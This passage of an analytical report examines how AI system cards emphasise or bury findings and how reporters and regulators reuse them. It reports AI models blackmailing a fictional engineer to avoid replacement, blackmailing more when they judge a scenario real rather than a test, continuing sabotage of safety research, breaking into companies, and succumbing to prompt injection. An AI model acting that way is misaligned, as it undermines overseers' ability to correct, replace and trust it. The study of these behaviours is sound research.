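In the best-known study of readability, Feng Li (2008) scored American annual reports with the Fog index, which estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs. The index adds the average number of words in a sentence to the percentage of words with three or more syllables, then multiplies the total by 0.4. Calder, the imaginary maker of an office assistant, could write, "The tool wiped the shared backup in one job out of two hundred." That sentence has 13 words, none of them long, so it scores 5.2. Calder could also write, "Infrequently, the assistant initiated modifications to collaborative storage locations beyond the authorisation communicated by the user." Half of that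 sentence's 16 words are long, so it scores 0.4 × (16 + 50), or 26.4.

Li found that companies with lower earnings published reports that were longer and harder to read, as measured by the Fog index. Among profitable companies, those with more readable reports had more persistent profits. This pattern is consistent with managers burying bad news in difficult prose, but Robert Bloomfield argued in a response to the paper that bad news may just take more explaining. A company that has closed two factories and written off a subsidiary has more to describe than one that had a good year.

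The index also doesn't detect vagueness in short, simple sentences. Calder could write "The tool rarely touches shared files", which scores 2.4 but tells the customer almost nothing. Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald objected in 2014 that many long words in business reports, such as "company" and "operations", give investors no trouble. A system card full of words like "evaluation" and "cybersecurity" would likewise score badly, even if its readers knew those words.

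Gaia Melloni, Ariela Caglio and Paolo Perego (2017) studied early adopters of integrated reports, which combine financial results with social and environmental ones. When financial performance was weak, the reports were longer, harder to read and more optimistic. Companies with poor social performance also gave less information about sustainability. A bad year may take more words to explain, so the extra length is easier to justify than the optimism. Even so, sincere managers often believe that things are about to improve. Brennan and Merkl-Davies list hubris and the habit of making sense of events afterwards as alternative explanations to deliberate manipulation.

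Another approach compares two documents about the same company's results. Brennan and Merkl-Davies cite work by Angela Davis and Isho Tama-Sweet (2012), who found less pessimistic language in earnings press releases than in the management discussion that accompanies a company's formal accounts. Both documents cover the same business, so differences between good and bad companies cannot easily explain the gap. It may instead arise because press releases have different readers and must be short. An AI company could defend a launch post that is more optimistic than its system card on the same grounds.

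The strongest evidence of intent comes from *Tone Management* (2014), by Xuan Huang, Siew Hong Teoh and Yinglei Zhang. They predicted how positive an earnings release should be from facts such as the company's performance, risk and complexity, then measured how far the actual wording departed from the prediction. Companies whose wording was unusually positive later had worse earnings and cash flows. Their share prices rose when the release came out and tended to fall back over the next two quarters. If the positive wording had conveyed useful private information, the later results should have been better.

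The timing is the strongest evidence that the wording was deliberate. It was unusually positive around share sales and mergers, when a high share price helps the company. It was unusually negative around grants of stock options, when managers benefit from a low price because it usually sets what they will pay for their shares. A naturally optimistic temperament would not explain negative wording before an option grant. Still, this is a pattern across many companies, and it doesn't prove that any single release was written to mislead. Nobody can yet run the same test on system cards, because no later figure measures a model's safety the way next year's earnings measure a company's profits.

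### The Fable 5 card under inspection

Outsiders can now read a system card closely against its own evidence. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises an attempt by a Norwegian research centre, which compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with others from OpenAI and Google. At the time, outsiders had little but the card to go on, because an American export-control order had led Anthropic to switch off both models for everyone.

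Simula objects that Anthropic reports several safety regressions "quietly beneath a reassuring headline", and calls this the clearest sign that the presentation goes further than the evidence supports. It cites weaker protection against prompt injection, poorer handling of self-harm, and a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that Mythos 5 is about seven times more likely than older models to compromise safety research.

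The first two complaints are mostly right. The browser results are a regression, at least with the safeguards then in use, and the summary omits them. The summary does include the self-harm regression, but below more comforting sentences.

The third complaint is harder to judge. The institute ran two kinds of test. In the first, it gave the model research tasks and saw no sabotage. In the second, it had the model continue a transcript in which sabotage had already begun, as if the model itself had started it. Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage 14% of the time, Mythos Preview 2%, and the two Opus models 1% each. "Seven times" is right for the comparison with Mythos Preview, but only when the sabotage is already under way. Simula leaves that condition out of its summary, so a reader could easily conclude that the model sabotages research unprompted.

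Anthropic errs in the other direction. Its list of key findings calls Mythos 5 "somewhat more vulnerable" to such attacks than other recent models, and adds that Anthropic does not find this "fully novel or actively dangerous". The institute, in a passage printed thirty pages later, calls the rate "significantly higher" and the result "noteworthy". It warns that a model which readily continues bad behaviour could turn a small lapse in real use into a lasting one, but adds that the model may never meet such a situation outside a test. Mythos 5 never began sabotaging safety research, but it continued sabotage already under way 14% of the time, against 2% or less for earlier models. "Somewhat" is a weak word for that difference. The two-page summary at the front of the card omits the result, although one sentence would have been enough to report it.

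Simula also found that outsiders cannot reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, because some depend on internal testing software or private methods, and others on large computing budgets or settings that Anthropic doesn't offer to the public. The centre found similar limits in the documents from OpenAI and Google, and comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. It rated Anthropic above both rivals for comparing its models with competitors' and for admitting that test questions had leaked into training data, but complained that Anthropic had stopped giving some details about such leaks.

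*Silent Updates* (2026) points out that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 does not state which versions of its models OpenAI tested. Across forty pages, OpenAI gives safety scores for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, but these are names of model families, and developers who buy access get dated versions. An outsider who gets a different score therefore can't tell whether OpenAI made a mistake or tested a different version.

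In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule tried to measure the problem by rating 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford University evaluation project. Mahule rated 38.1% of the claims well supported, 20.1% unsubstantiated and the rest in between. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

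An unsubstantiated claim may still be true. The study also covers documents quite unlike the cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Its margin of error (33.5% to 42.8% for the well-supported share) accounts only for sampling error, and a stricter or more lenient judge might have rated the claims differently. The gap between safety claims and the rest is harder to dismiss, and it matters because readers are least likely to get evidence on safety, where they need it most.

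### What buyers do with a vendor's own account

Large developers employ people to write their cards, but most companies that sell AI products to local governments are much smaller, and many build on someone else's model. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments unrelated to the research centre GovAI, asks these vendors to fill in a "FactSheet" of 23 open-ended questions and publishes the answers in a searchable registry.

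Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, scored 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed nine people at vendors and ten in public agencies. Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for and where it shouldn't be used. 16 of the 39 FactSheets got full marks for this, while 22 got the lowest mark for training data. Vendors gave no performance results in 21 of the FactSheets, although in 18 of those they named a measure, such as accuracy. The figures they did give were often like one vendor's "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", with no description of the test. Another vendor answered the question about performance with the time its product saved on writing reports.

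The interviews help explain why. Several vendors saw the registry as free advertising, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs". That visibility also gave vendors a reason to hold back, since competitors could read their answers. Some vendors could not answer because they had built their product on a model such as GPT-4 and knew little about its training. A city that buys one of these products probably depends on the original developer's system card, with its emphasis and gaps, for what it can learn about the underlying model.

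Some buyers didn't want more detail. One official told Kuehnert and colleagues that the programming didn't matter and that the question was "how does it solve the problem?" Others wanted to know about training data and bias but doubted that their agency had the expertise to interpret a technical answer. The FactSheets were more useful for starting conversations. If a vendor wrote that it controlled bias through "a mandatory human review process", an official could ask what the reviewers did. Kuehnert and colleagues therefore advise the coalition to keep the FactSheet for early discussions and not to base its planned quality certificate on the answers alone. Officials can ask follow-up questions because the vendor wants the sale, but most readers of a system card have no such leverage over the company that wrote it.

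### When a printed fact counts as disclosed

Anthropic has a good reply to Simula's main complaint. All the regressions on the list are in the card, usually with figures, and Simula found them by reading it. A summary of a document more than 300 pages long has to leave most of it out. If the summary included every setback, readers would struggle to pick out the serious ones.

Whether that reply succeeds depends on who reads what. David Hirshleifer and Siew Hong Teoh (2003) modelled a stock market in which some investors pay full attention to a company's disclosures and others notice only what is prominent. In the simplest case, the share price is an average of the two groups' valuations:

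price = f × H + (1 − f) × D,

where f is the share of investors who notice only the headline, H is what they think the company is worth, and D is what the attentive investors think after reading the details. Suppose Calder's shares look worth $100 from the headline and $60 once someone has read about the wiped backups. If three-quarters of investors stop at the headline, the price is 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 60, or $90. Moving the backups into the headline would cut the price to $60, without telling anyone a fact that Calder had not already published. The attentive investors don't push the price down to $60 by themselves, because betting heavily against everyone else is risky.

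Still, they lower the price by $10, which gives inattentive buyers some protection. The price of an AI product doesn't protect its buyers this way. A company that sets up a browser agent after skimming the summary pays the same as a competitor that read the details, and faces the full risk. The first school's confidence that readers will see through spin and punish it therefore applies poorly to AI, unless someone who has read the details acts on them.

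That may have happened with one safeguard in Fable 5, which Anthropic added to stop people using the model to develop rival AI models. Simula criticised what appears to be the first version, because it made the model worse at advanced tasks and users weren't explicitly told. Two days after publishing the card, Anthropic recorded in the change log that an Opus model now takes over such requests. Anthropic gives no reason there, so it is unclear whether readers' complaints played a part. If they did, users who never opened the card benefited from the few people who read it closely. An obscure passage can be enough in a case like this, because the readers who understand it are also the ones it affects, and the company can fix the problem for everyone at once.

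A security engineer choosing a browser agent can likewise find the regression in the table on page 97, which includes earlier models for comparison. But a manager at a small firm who reads only the summary learns that the model is "broadly comparable" to its predecessors on malicious attacks, and switches it on without knowing about the regression. The defence is weakest when the summary would lead a reader to a different decision than the body would, and nobody is likely to warn them in time.

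Anthropic has shown that a summary can include an unfavorable comparison and still be readable. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, it rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". It goes further in the summary of the card for Fable 5.1, where it raises its rating of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" and gives the reason in the next sentence.

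## How reporters select and reuse company material

Most people who hear about a system card hear about it from a news story. The reporter has usually had a few hours to decide which findings to pass on, and little to work from except the company's own text. A good reporter can correct the company's emphasis, but that takes more time and money than repeating it.

### What a prepared document saves

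In 1982, Oscar Gandy described information subsidies as spreading persuasive messages "by reducing their costs" (quoted in Lewis, Williams and Franklin, *A Compromised Fourth Estate?*, 2008). A company pays its staff to gather facts, write them up and supply quotations, and a newsroom gets the result free. The subsidy can work even if the reporter doesn't feel grateful to the company or trust it.

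Suppose a reporter has one afternoon to write about the office assistant made by Calder, the imaginary company whose card has forty pages on biological weapons. The assistant also wipes a shared backup about once in every 200 jobs. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing this even once, she would have to run about 600 jobs, which would take 50 hours at five minutes each, and she would first have to think of checking shared backups. She can summarise the forty pages in an hour, so she writes about biological weapons.

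When a company documents something, including its own faults, it makes that subject easier to report. If Calder had printed the deletion rate and published its logs, the reporter could have written about lost backups in the same afternoon.

Readers save time when reporters choose for them, and Peress and Ahern (2022) set out a simple model of the savings in *The Role of Media in Financial Decision-Making*. Applied to AI, the model might involve 1,000 buyers considering ten products that each take an hour to assess. If every buyer studies every product, they spend 10,000 hours in total. If a news outlet studies all ten and picks out the five worth considering, the outlet spends ten hours and the buyers spend 5,000. The model assumes that the outlet picks the right five. An outlet that picked the five with the clearest press releases would save buyers just as much time but send them to the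 wrong products.

### How much news arrives ready-made

Lewis and colleagues tried to measure how much British journalists relied on this material. They collected 2,207 domestic news items from four serious newspapers and the *Daily Mail*, and 402 from television and radio, over two separate weeks in the spring of 2006. For each item, they looked for a matching press release or matching copy from a news agency, which sells ready-written stories to other outlets.

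| Where the content came from | Newspapers | Broadcast |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly or mainly public relations | 19% | 17% |
| Wholly or mainly agencies or other media | 49% | 27% |
| Wholly or mainly any of these | 60% | 34% |
| Entirely other information | 12% | 18% |

Readers had little chance of noticing reused material. Newspapers named a reporter on 72% of the items and credited a news agency on 1%. Public relations material also reached newspapers through the agencies. Of 259 stories that seemed to come wholly from public relations, 47% closely matched agency copy, so a newspaper could print a company's account without opening its press release.

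Reporters also often failed to check information thoroughly. The researchers found that 87% of stories relied on one main source. Newspapers visibly tried to verify the information or put it in context in only half of those cases, and did so meaningfully in fewer than one in five. Broadcasters did so thoroughly in 42%.

These figures probably understate the influence of public relations, because the team counted only material it could trace. One publicist told the team that he avoided mass press releases and instead placed interviews with a few chosen outlets. But a story can follow a press release closely and still be true and worth printing. The *Times* reproduced a Ministry of Defence announcement about a George Cross almost word for word, which seems to have done no harm.

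In a companion paper, *Four Rumours and an Explanation*, Lewis and colleagues (2008) attribute the reliance mainly to workload. National newspaper groups' editorial staff numbers stayed fairly steady through the 1990s, at around 500 per group, while the papers added pages, supplements and then websites. The health editor of the *Times* told them, "We are 'churning' stories today, not writing them." Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that public relations could widen the range of voices in the news, but in practice business supplied 38% of the public relations material in newspapers, and charities and campaign groups supplied 11%.

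Health stories relied on such material more than stories on any other subject, with 37% coming wholly or mainly from it. For example, a *Daily Mail* article on a new hay fever vaccine added nothing to the drug company's press release. Health may be the closest parallel to AI, since both subjects are technical and a company often holds the data.

Reporters can also use a company's prepared story as a starting point. When an online lender publicised research claiming that young people were becoming more impatient, newspapers repeated it fairly uncritically. BBC radio's *Today* programme used it to introduce a debate, and its extra reporting consisted mainly of inviting one critic, a psychologist who attacked both the findings and the practice of commissioning hasty research for publicity.

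### What emphasis and timing do to share prices

Share prices give a rough measure of whether copying affects anybody's beliefs, which counting copied sentences doesn't show. Peress and Ahern describe a 1991 study by Stice of companies that filed their earnings with the American regulator before the *Wall Street Journal* reported them. Prices responded to the newspaper report and not to the earlier filing, even though the filing had already made the numbers public.

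Many companies report two profit figures, one under standard accounting rules and a "street" figure that excludes items they consider unusual. *The Role of the Business Press as an Information Intermediary* (Bushee, Core and colleagues, 2010) summarizes a finding by Alexander Dyck and Luigi Zingales (2003) that share prices react more strongly to whichever figure the press reports first. A company that puts the flattering figure at the top of its release may therefore benefit if reporters keep its order. But the finding could also arise because reporters lead with the figure they expect investors to care about anyway.

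In *Who Writes the News?* (2014), Kenneth Ahern and Denis Sosyura found better evidence that companies use the press deliberately. They studied more than 500 mergers between 2000 and 2008 in which the buyer paid with its own shares. A buyer that has agreed to pay $1 billion must hand over 20 million shares if they trade at $50, but only about 19.2 million if they trade at $52. A buyer that fixes the number of shares during the negotiations therefore wants a high share price at that time, even if the price falls later. In other mergers the two sides fix the number only when the deal closes, so a rise during the negotiations doesn't help the buyer.

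Buyers paying with a fixed number of shares issued nine extra news releases, roughly 10% more than usual, during negotiations that averaged about 64 days, according to the University of Michigan, where both researchers worked. The other buyers showed no increase. The extra releases led to more articles, and share prices rose for a while. In the three days around the merger announcement, buyers paying with a fixed number of shares lost about 4.1% of their value, against 2.5% for the others, and the decline continued for two months.

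The study is persuasive because it compares two kinds of deal. Good news that arrived by chance would not keep coming just when one kind of buyer needed it. The releases did not need to contain anything false. Sosyura and Ahern concluded that even stale news could raise a share price if enough outlets repeated it.

Still, press coverage seems to help investors. Bushee and colleagues examined 600,478 articles about 1,182 medium-sized American companies between 1993 and 2004. They measured the gap between the prices at which traders will buy and sell a share, which widens when some traders fear that others know more than they do. Around earnings announcements, the gap narrowed more for companies that received more press coverage, even after allowing for what the companies published.

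This benefit came mostly from spreading information widely, and less from the quantity or quality of what reporters added. *Media abnormal tone, earnings announcements* (2021) does find that the tone of news articles carries information beyond the company's press release and its call with investors. But if the benefit comes mostly from wide distribution, the public depends heavily on what the company released.

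### Why a reporter might prefer bad news

Journalists have a reputation for printing bad news, even though companies send out mostly good news. The usual explanation is that bad news sells. *A theory of financial media* (Goldman, Martel and Schneemeier, 2022) offers another, in which the reporter cares only about being useful to readers.

In their model, a company's true position is equally likely to be good or bad. A company in a good position announces good news. One in a bad position tries to pass itself off as good and succeeds with probability m. Manipulation here includes flattering emphasis as well as outright falsehood. Half of all companies therefore announce good news truthfully, and another m/2 announce it misleadingly. The chance that a good announcement is true is

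(1/2) / (1/2 + m/2) = 1/(1 + m).

If m is 0.5, an announcement of good news is true two times out of three, while an announcement of bad news is always true because no company in the model gains by looking worse than it is. Bad news is therefore more useful to readers, and the reporter is more likely to cover it.

Goldman and colleagues illustrate the result with a hundred companies and an m of 0.4. The reporter covers 40% of the good announcements and 60% of the bad ones:

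| | Announcements | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Good news, true | 50 | 20 |
| Good news, misleading | 20 | 8 |
| Bad news, true | 30 | 18 |

Good news makes up 70% of the announcements but only 61% of the stories, so the reporter does lean towards bad news. Most stories are still positive, and eight of the 28 positive ones are misleading. A researcher who read only the newspaper stories might think the reporter was soft on business, while an executive who compared the stories with the announcements would complain that they were too negative.

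The reporter's presence also gives companies more reason to manipulate. The best-informed traders already know the truth, so a company can mislead only people who rely on the news. If a good company is worth 100 points and a bad one is worth nothing, readers who know that m is 0.4 will value a company with a good announcement at 100/1.4, or about 71. If readers make up half the market and the reporter covers 40% of good announcements, a successful manipulation raises the price by 0.5 × 0.4 × 71, or about 14 points on average, compared with zero if there were no reporter. The 14-point estimate leaves out the chance that the share price itself reveals the truth.

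Prices nevertheless become more accurate on average, though a few companies end up overpriced. Some people buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the company, such as needing cash, and their trades push the price away from its true value. When the reporter's readers trade on useful but imperfect information, these random trades affect the price less. Readers also expect some manipulation, so they discount good news.

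How well readers judge an announcement depends heavily on whether they know how common manipulation is. If they thought m was 0.1 when it was 0.4, they would trust a good announcement 91% of the time instead of 71%. Investors can learn how common manipulation is from later profits, but readers of AI risk documents seldom get such feedback, so the model's reassuring conclusion about accuracy is its least likely result to apply to them.

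Goldman and colleagues also consider a reporter who can investigate. She looks into only the good announcements, since she already knows the bad ones are true, and she digs harder the more manipulation she expects.

A reporter who followed the original model would give companies' admissions of danger the most coverage and the least checking. That would be a mistake in AI wherever admitting danger also advertises the product. Suppose half of all new models could give a hacker serious help, and their makers say so. Makers of the other half make the same claim with probability m, because customers like powerful models. The chance that an admission of danger is true is then 1/(1 + m), so if m is 0.5, one admission in three is misleading.

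Companies are more likely to exaggerate risks than to invent them, and some admissions don't advertise anything. A reporter could sensibly accept Calder's admission about lost backups and save her checking for claims that a model is too powerful to release.

### Coverage of AI

Before developers published system cards, British reporters already relied heavily on AI companies for their stories. The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* reports a 2018 study of six outlets over eight months. Nearly 60% of the articles centred on new industry products, announcements and initiatives. A third used industry sources, mostly senior executives. That was nearly twice as many as used academics and six times as many as used government sources.

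That was before ChatGPT, and most of the announcements advertised benefits, so the percentages should not be applied to today's coverage of risk. The reason for the pattern may apply better. J. Scott Brennen, the study's lead author, pointed to cuts in specialist reporting, including science and technology. A newsroom without a specialist will find a long technical document especially hard to question.

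Some researchers hope that the press can restrain AI companies where the law does not. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) tests this idea with a simulation. Developers choose whether to make their product safe, which costs more, and users choose whether to adopt it. Users can follow a careful outlet, which charges for its work and correctly identifies a developer's choice with probability q, or a free outlet, which does not investigate and is right half the time.

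Their assumptions imply a simple condition when every user follows the careful outlet. Let b be what a developer earns from adoption and c the extra cost of safety. A safe developer wins adoption with probability q and earns qb − c on average. An unsafe one wins it only when the outlet makes a mistake, and earns (1 − q)b. Safety pays if

(2q − 1)b > c.

If a developer has $100 million at stake and an outlet is right 90% of the time, the developer should be willing to spend up to $80 million on safety. If the outlet is right 60% of the time, the limit falls to $20 million. If it does no better than chance, the developer has no reason to spend anything. In the simulations, cooperation also collapses when good reporting costs users too much.

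The paper describes what could happen and does not measure real coverage. It also assumes that the careful outlet makes its own observations, but a reporter who rewrites a system card is only as reliable as the card. Its most convincing real example does not involve a prepared document. In 2024 a Vox journalist uncovered contract terms that stopped departing OpenAI employees from criticising the company, and OpenAI removed the terms after the story appeared.

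### The blackmail test

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. The alignment chapter of its system card described a test in which the model played an assistant at a fictional company. Testers gave it emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. They also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer called off the replacement. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing the model's values.

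Anthropic reported alongside the figure that earlier Claude models had also tried blackmail, though less often. It also said that the model strongly preferred ethical options, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, when it had them. For this test, Anthropic had deliberately limited the model to blackmailing the engineer or accepting being replaced.

TechCrunch covered the finding the same day under the headline *Anthropic's new AI model turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline*. The BBC followed with *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed*.

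| Detail in the card | TechCrunch headline | BBC headline |
|---|---|---|
| The model tried blackmail | Kept | Kept |
| It faced removal | Kept | Kept |
| The company and engineer were fictional | Dropped | Dropped |
| The model's only alternative was to accept replacement | Dropped | Dropped |
| Earlier Claude models did it too | Dropped | Dropped |

Anyone who read only the TechCrunch headline could reasonably have concluded that the model was threatening Anthropic's real engineers. Both articles corrected this impression lower down. TechCrunch explained that Anthropic designed the scenario to make blackmail a last resort, and the BBC reported that the model had only two choices. The BBC also quoted Anthropic researcher Aengus Lynch, who said other companies' models did the same. The reporters had read the card properly, and context was lost mainly in the headlines.

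Anthropic does not appear to have steered the press towards this story. Its launch post was mostly about coding, and reporters picked the blackmail test out of a document of more than 100 pages. Peress and Ahern cite research showing that the press covers highly paid chief executives whether or not their pay is more than would be expected for their business. This suggests that a striking number attracts reporters more than an abnormal one does, and a computer attempting blackmail is more striking than high pay, so the test was an obvious choice. But the reporters still relied on Anthropic for the scenario, the percentage and the qualifications, which saved them the work of producing that information themselves.

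The card also reported that roughly one in ten prompt-injection attacks still succeeded with Anthropic's safeguards switched on. That figure makes a duller headline than the fictional engineer, but it mattered more to a business about to give the model access to its email.

Anthropic did the first large follow-up itself, with outside collaborators. In *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, Lynch and colleagues ran a version of the scenario on 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Anthropic said it knew of no such behaviour in real use.

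In another version, the researchers asked Claude to consider whether it was being tested. It blackmailed the engineer in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. A model's written conclusions about its situation may not drive its behaviour, but the difference between the two rates makes it harder to dismiss the result as play-acting.

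Anthropic published the code, which let outsiders change the parts of the scenario that the headlines had left out. Francesca Gomez did this in *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment* (2025), with ten models and 66,600 runs. Without any countermeasure, the models used blackmail in 38.73% of runs on average. The rate fell to 1.21% when Gomez gave them a way to report their concerns that guaranteed a pause and an independent review. Neither headline mentioned the lack of any alternative, which had greatly affected how often the models used blackmail.

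The disclosure widened scrutiny. Outsiders learned about models made by companies that had published nothing comparable, and someone outside Anthropic tested a remedy. The work still used a scenario that Anthropic had written, and a memorable scenario can draw more attention than it deserves. In July 2025, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argued in *Lessons from a Chimp* that research on scheming by AI models relied too heavily on anecdotes. They compared it with 1970s research on teaching apes to use language, in which enthusiasts had read too much into striking examples.

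### Announcing your own bad news

Anthropic disclosed the blackmail test before anyone else could. Trial lawyers call this stealing thunder. In an experiment published in 1993, Kipling Williams, Martin Bourgeois and Robert Croyle gave mock jurors a case in which the defendant had a previous conviction. Jurors were less likely to convict if the defence mentioned it first than if the prosecution revealed it. The advantage can disappear if jurors recognise the tactic, as it did in a later study by Lara Dolnik, Trevor Case and Williams when the opposing lawyer pointed it out.

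Journalists may respond differently from jurors. Laura Arpan and Donnalyn Pompper (2003) tested how journalists react when an organisation breaks the news of its own crisis. The journalists found its spokesperson more credible than one who waited for questions, but they were also more interested in the story. A company that discloses its own problems may therefore get more coverage, from reporters who are more inclined to believe its account.

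Evidence from real coverage is more limited. Shelley Wigley (2011) compared stories about two governors of New York. The press exposed Eliot Spitzer's use of prostitutes, while his successor, David Paterson, voluntarily disclosed his own affairs. Paterson received less coverage, and it was more favorable. But Spitzer was a former prosecutor caught up in a criminal investigation, so he would probably have fared worse however the news came out.

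The coverage of Claude Opus 4 fits the experiment with journalists better than the comparison of governors. Because Anthropic was candid, the first articles carried its description of the test and its reasons for caution about the result, with no rival account. Its candour did not limit the coverage or soften the headlines.

Google had the opposite experience after Gemini broke into three companies. Google's delay in confirming the break-ins became a news story of its own. If Google had announced them in May, reporters would probably have been more willing to accept its explanation, but the research gives little reason to think fewer reporters would have covered the story.

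## How published risk categories shape what outsiders test and regulate

AI developers choose which risks to cover in their system cards. They nearly always include biological weapons and cyberattacks, but rarely inequality or the pay of the people who label training data. Outsiders may adopt the same categories when they plan tests, grade companies or draft laws. If they do, the company has influenced what they examine, even if they distrust its conclusions.

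### What agenda-setting research found

During the 1968 presidential campaign, McCombs and Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill what concerned them most, regardless of what politicians were saying. They also measured how much the newspapers, magazines and television programmes that reached the town covered five issues, including foreign policy, welfare and civil rights. Voters cared most about the issues that received the most coverage. The correlation was 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. Most later comparisons have found correlations of at least 0.5.

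A correlation can't show whether the media shaped voters' concerns. Editors may have covered what readers already worried about, or both may have been responding to the same war and riots. McCombs and Shaw also pooled the voters' answers, so they could not tell whether any one person's worries matched that person's reading. A close match is also less impressive than it looks because there were only five issues. A random ordering of the voters' list would have a 1 in 24 chance of matching the media's order exactly or differing only by a swap of two neighbouring issues.

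Later experiments gave better evidence that news coverage causes changes in what people consider important. Shanto Iyengar, Mark Peters and Donald Kinder (1982) edited extra stories about weak military defences into television bulletins, and people who watched them for a week then rated defence a more important problem than they had before. A study of the 1960s found that public concern closely tracked coverage in news magazines, even though coverage of some subjects, such as urban riots, peaked before the events did.

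*Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) describes how the theory grew to cover which attributes of an issue or candidate stand out, as well as which subjects do, bringing the field closer to research on framing. The distinction between subject and attribute matters for risk documents. In a chapter on cyberattacks, companies usually measure how much a model would help a hacker, so readers think about hackers. When Gemini broke into three companies during a test, the worrying attribute was the model's own lack of restraint, which even a reader who knew a great deal about AI and hacking might not have thought to ask about.

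Researchers have also asked who sets the media's agenda. Candidates, governments and companies all try, and AI developers have an advantage because their documents save reporters work. But developers do not set the agenda for general news. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) started with 31,252 articles about AI from 115 outlets in six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and sorted the harms in them by type. Socioeconomic and environmental risks ranked first overall. Right-leaning American outlets gave the most attention to malicious use, while left-leaning ones focused most on socioeconomic and environmental harm.

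No major safety framework has a category for inequality, so these reporters evidently found their subjects elsewhere. The sample leaves out paywalled articles and ends before the longest system cards appeared. Still, if companies' categories strongly influence anyone, it is more likely to be the much smaller group who test models and write rules for them.

### Who took the categories from whom

Several risk categories began outside the companies that now use them. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines could leave human intelligence far behind, and today's tests of automated AI research address the same fear. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues at a small drug-discovery company changed a model built to avoid toxic molecules so that it searched for them instead, and it generated 40,000 candidates in under six hours. Before GPT-4's release in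 March 2023, the nonprofit team that became METR tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources. OpenAI reported the tests in GPT-4's system card, and Anthropic included tests for similar abilities in its first safety framework that September.

The main documents since then overlap heavily:

| Date | Document | Main dangers covered |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Paper by Toby Shevlane and colleagues at AI companies, universities and nonprofits | Nine abilities, including cyberattack, acquiring weapons, manipulation, AI development and self-proliferation |
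| July 2023 | Seven companies' commitments to the White House | Biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyberattack; tool use; self-replication; bias |
| September 2023 | Anthropic's first framework | Catastrophic misuse; autonomy |
| December 2023 | OpenAI's first framework | Cyberattack; biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; autonomy |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind's first framework | Autonomy; biological weapons; cyberattack; machine-learning research |
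| July 2025 | European code of practice | Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; harmful manipulation |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | The same weapons; cyberattack or serious crime by an unsupervised model; a model evading control |

Similar wording is better evidence that the laws copied the frameworks than the fact that the frameworks came first. The White House commitments mention systems that lower "barriers to entry" for making weapons, and models that "self-replicate". Similar phrases appear three months later in a code of conduct from the G7 group of rich democracies, and later in the introductory text of the EU's AI Act. The Biden administration and the companies had agreed on the original list together, so the companies helped write words that ended up in European law.

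In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers it formally tracks. The European code still included harmful manipulation in July, and Google DeepMind added it to its own framework in September. Google may have had reasons other than the code, but the code itself shows that regulators don't just copy the categories companies publish. Automated AI research matters a great deal to the companies, but neither the European code nor the Californian law treats it as a separate danger.

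Companies may have more influence over how risks are tested than over which risks are covered. Legislators in California, New York and Illinois defined what counts as a catastrophe but left companies to decide how to assess the risk of one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) sets out the three states' matching provisions, under which developers summarise the risk assessments they carried out under their own frameworks.

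A draft Shanghai standard that the institute describes covers malicious software, biological and chemical weapons, deception, and self-replication or self-improvement. Its drafters may have read the American documents, or they may have reached a similar list independently, since a pathogen or a runaway program would be as dangerous in China as in the United States.

### How outside testers end up with the same headings

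Outside tests of new models mostly fall under the risk categories that the companies publish. For GPT-5.5, the Future of Life Institute records biology tests by the nonprofit SecureBio and by CAISI, an American government centre. CAISI, the security company Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute also tested the model's hacking ability. Google cites early results from a laboratory trial by Panoplia Laboratories on whether Gemini helps with biological work.

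Published risk categories shape outside testing partly because companies decide whom to invite and what to pay for. OpenAI, for example, runs a "bio bug bounty", which rewards people who get past its safeguards on biology. A researcher who needs the income will probably choose that over an unpaid study of how a chatbot affects friendships.

But many testers would have chosen these subjects without encouragement. SecureBio exists to prevent biological catastrophes. The British institute began in November 2023 with a wider remit that included effects on society. The government narrowed that remit in February 2025, when ministers changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name and announced that it would not focus on bias.

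Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed more than 150 documents to see what 13 organisations disclose about the effects of their models. It found that the organisations prioritise collecting feedback on security risks over feedback on broader safety concerns. Someone who discovers a way to steal data through a chatbot is more likely to find a reporting form than someone whose brother has stopped talking to anyone except a chatbot. The public therefore knows something about security incidents but not how common most other misuses and harms are.

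### What scorecards inherit from the documents they score

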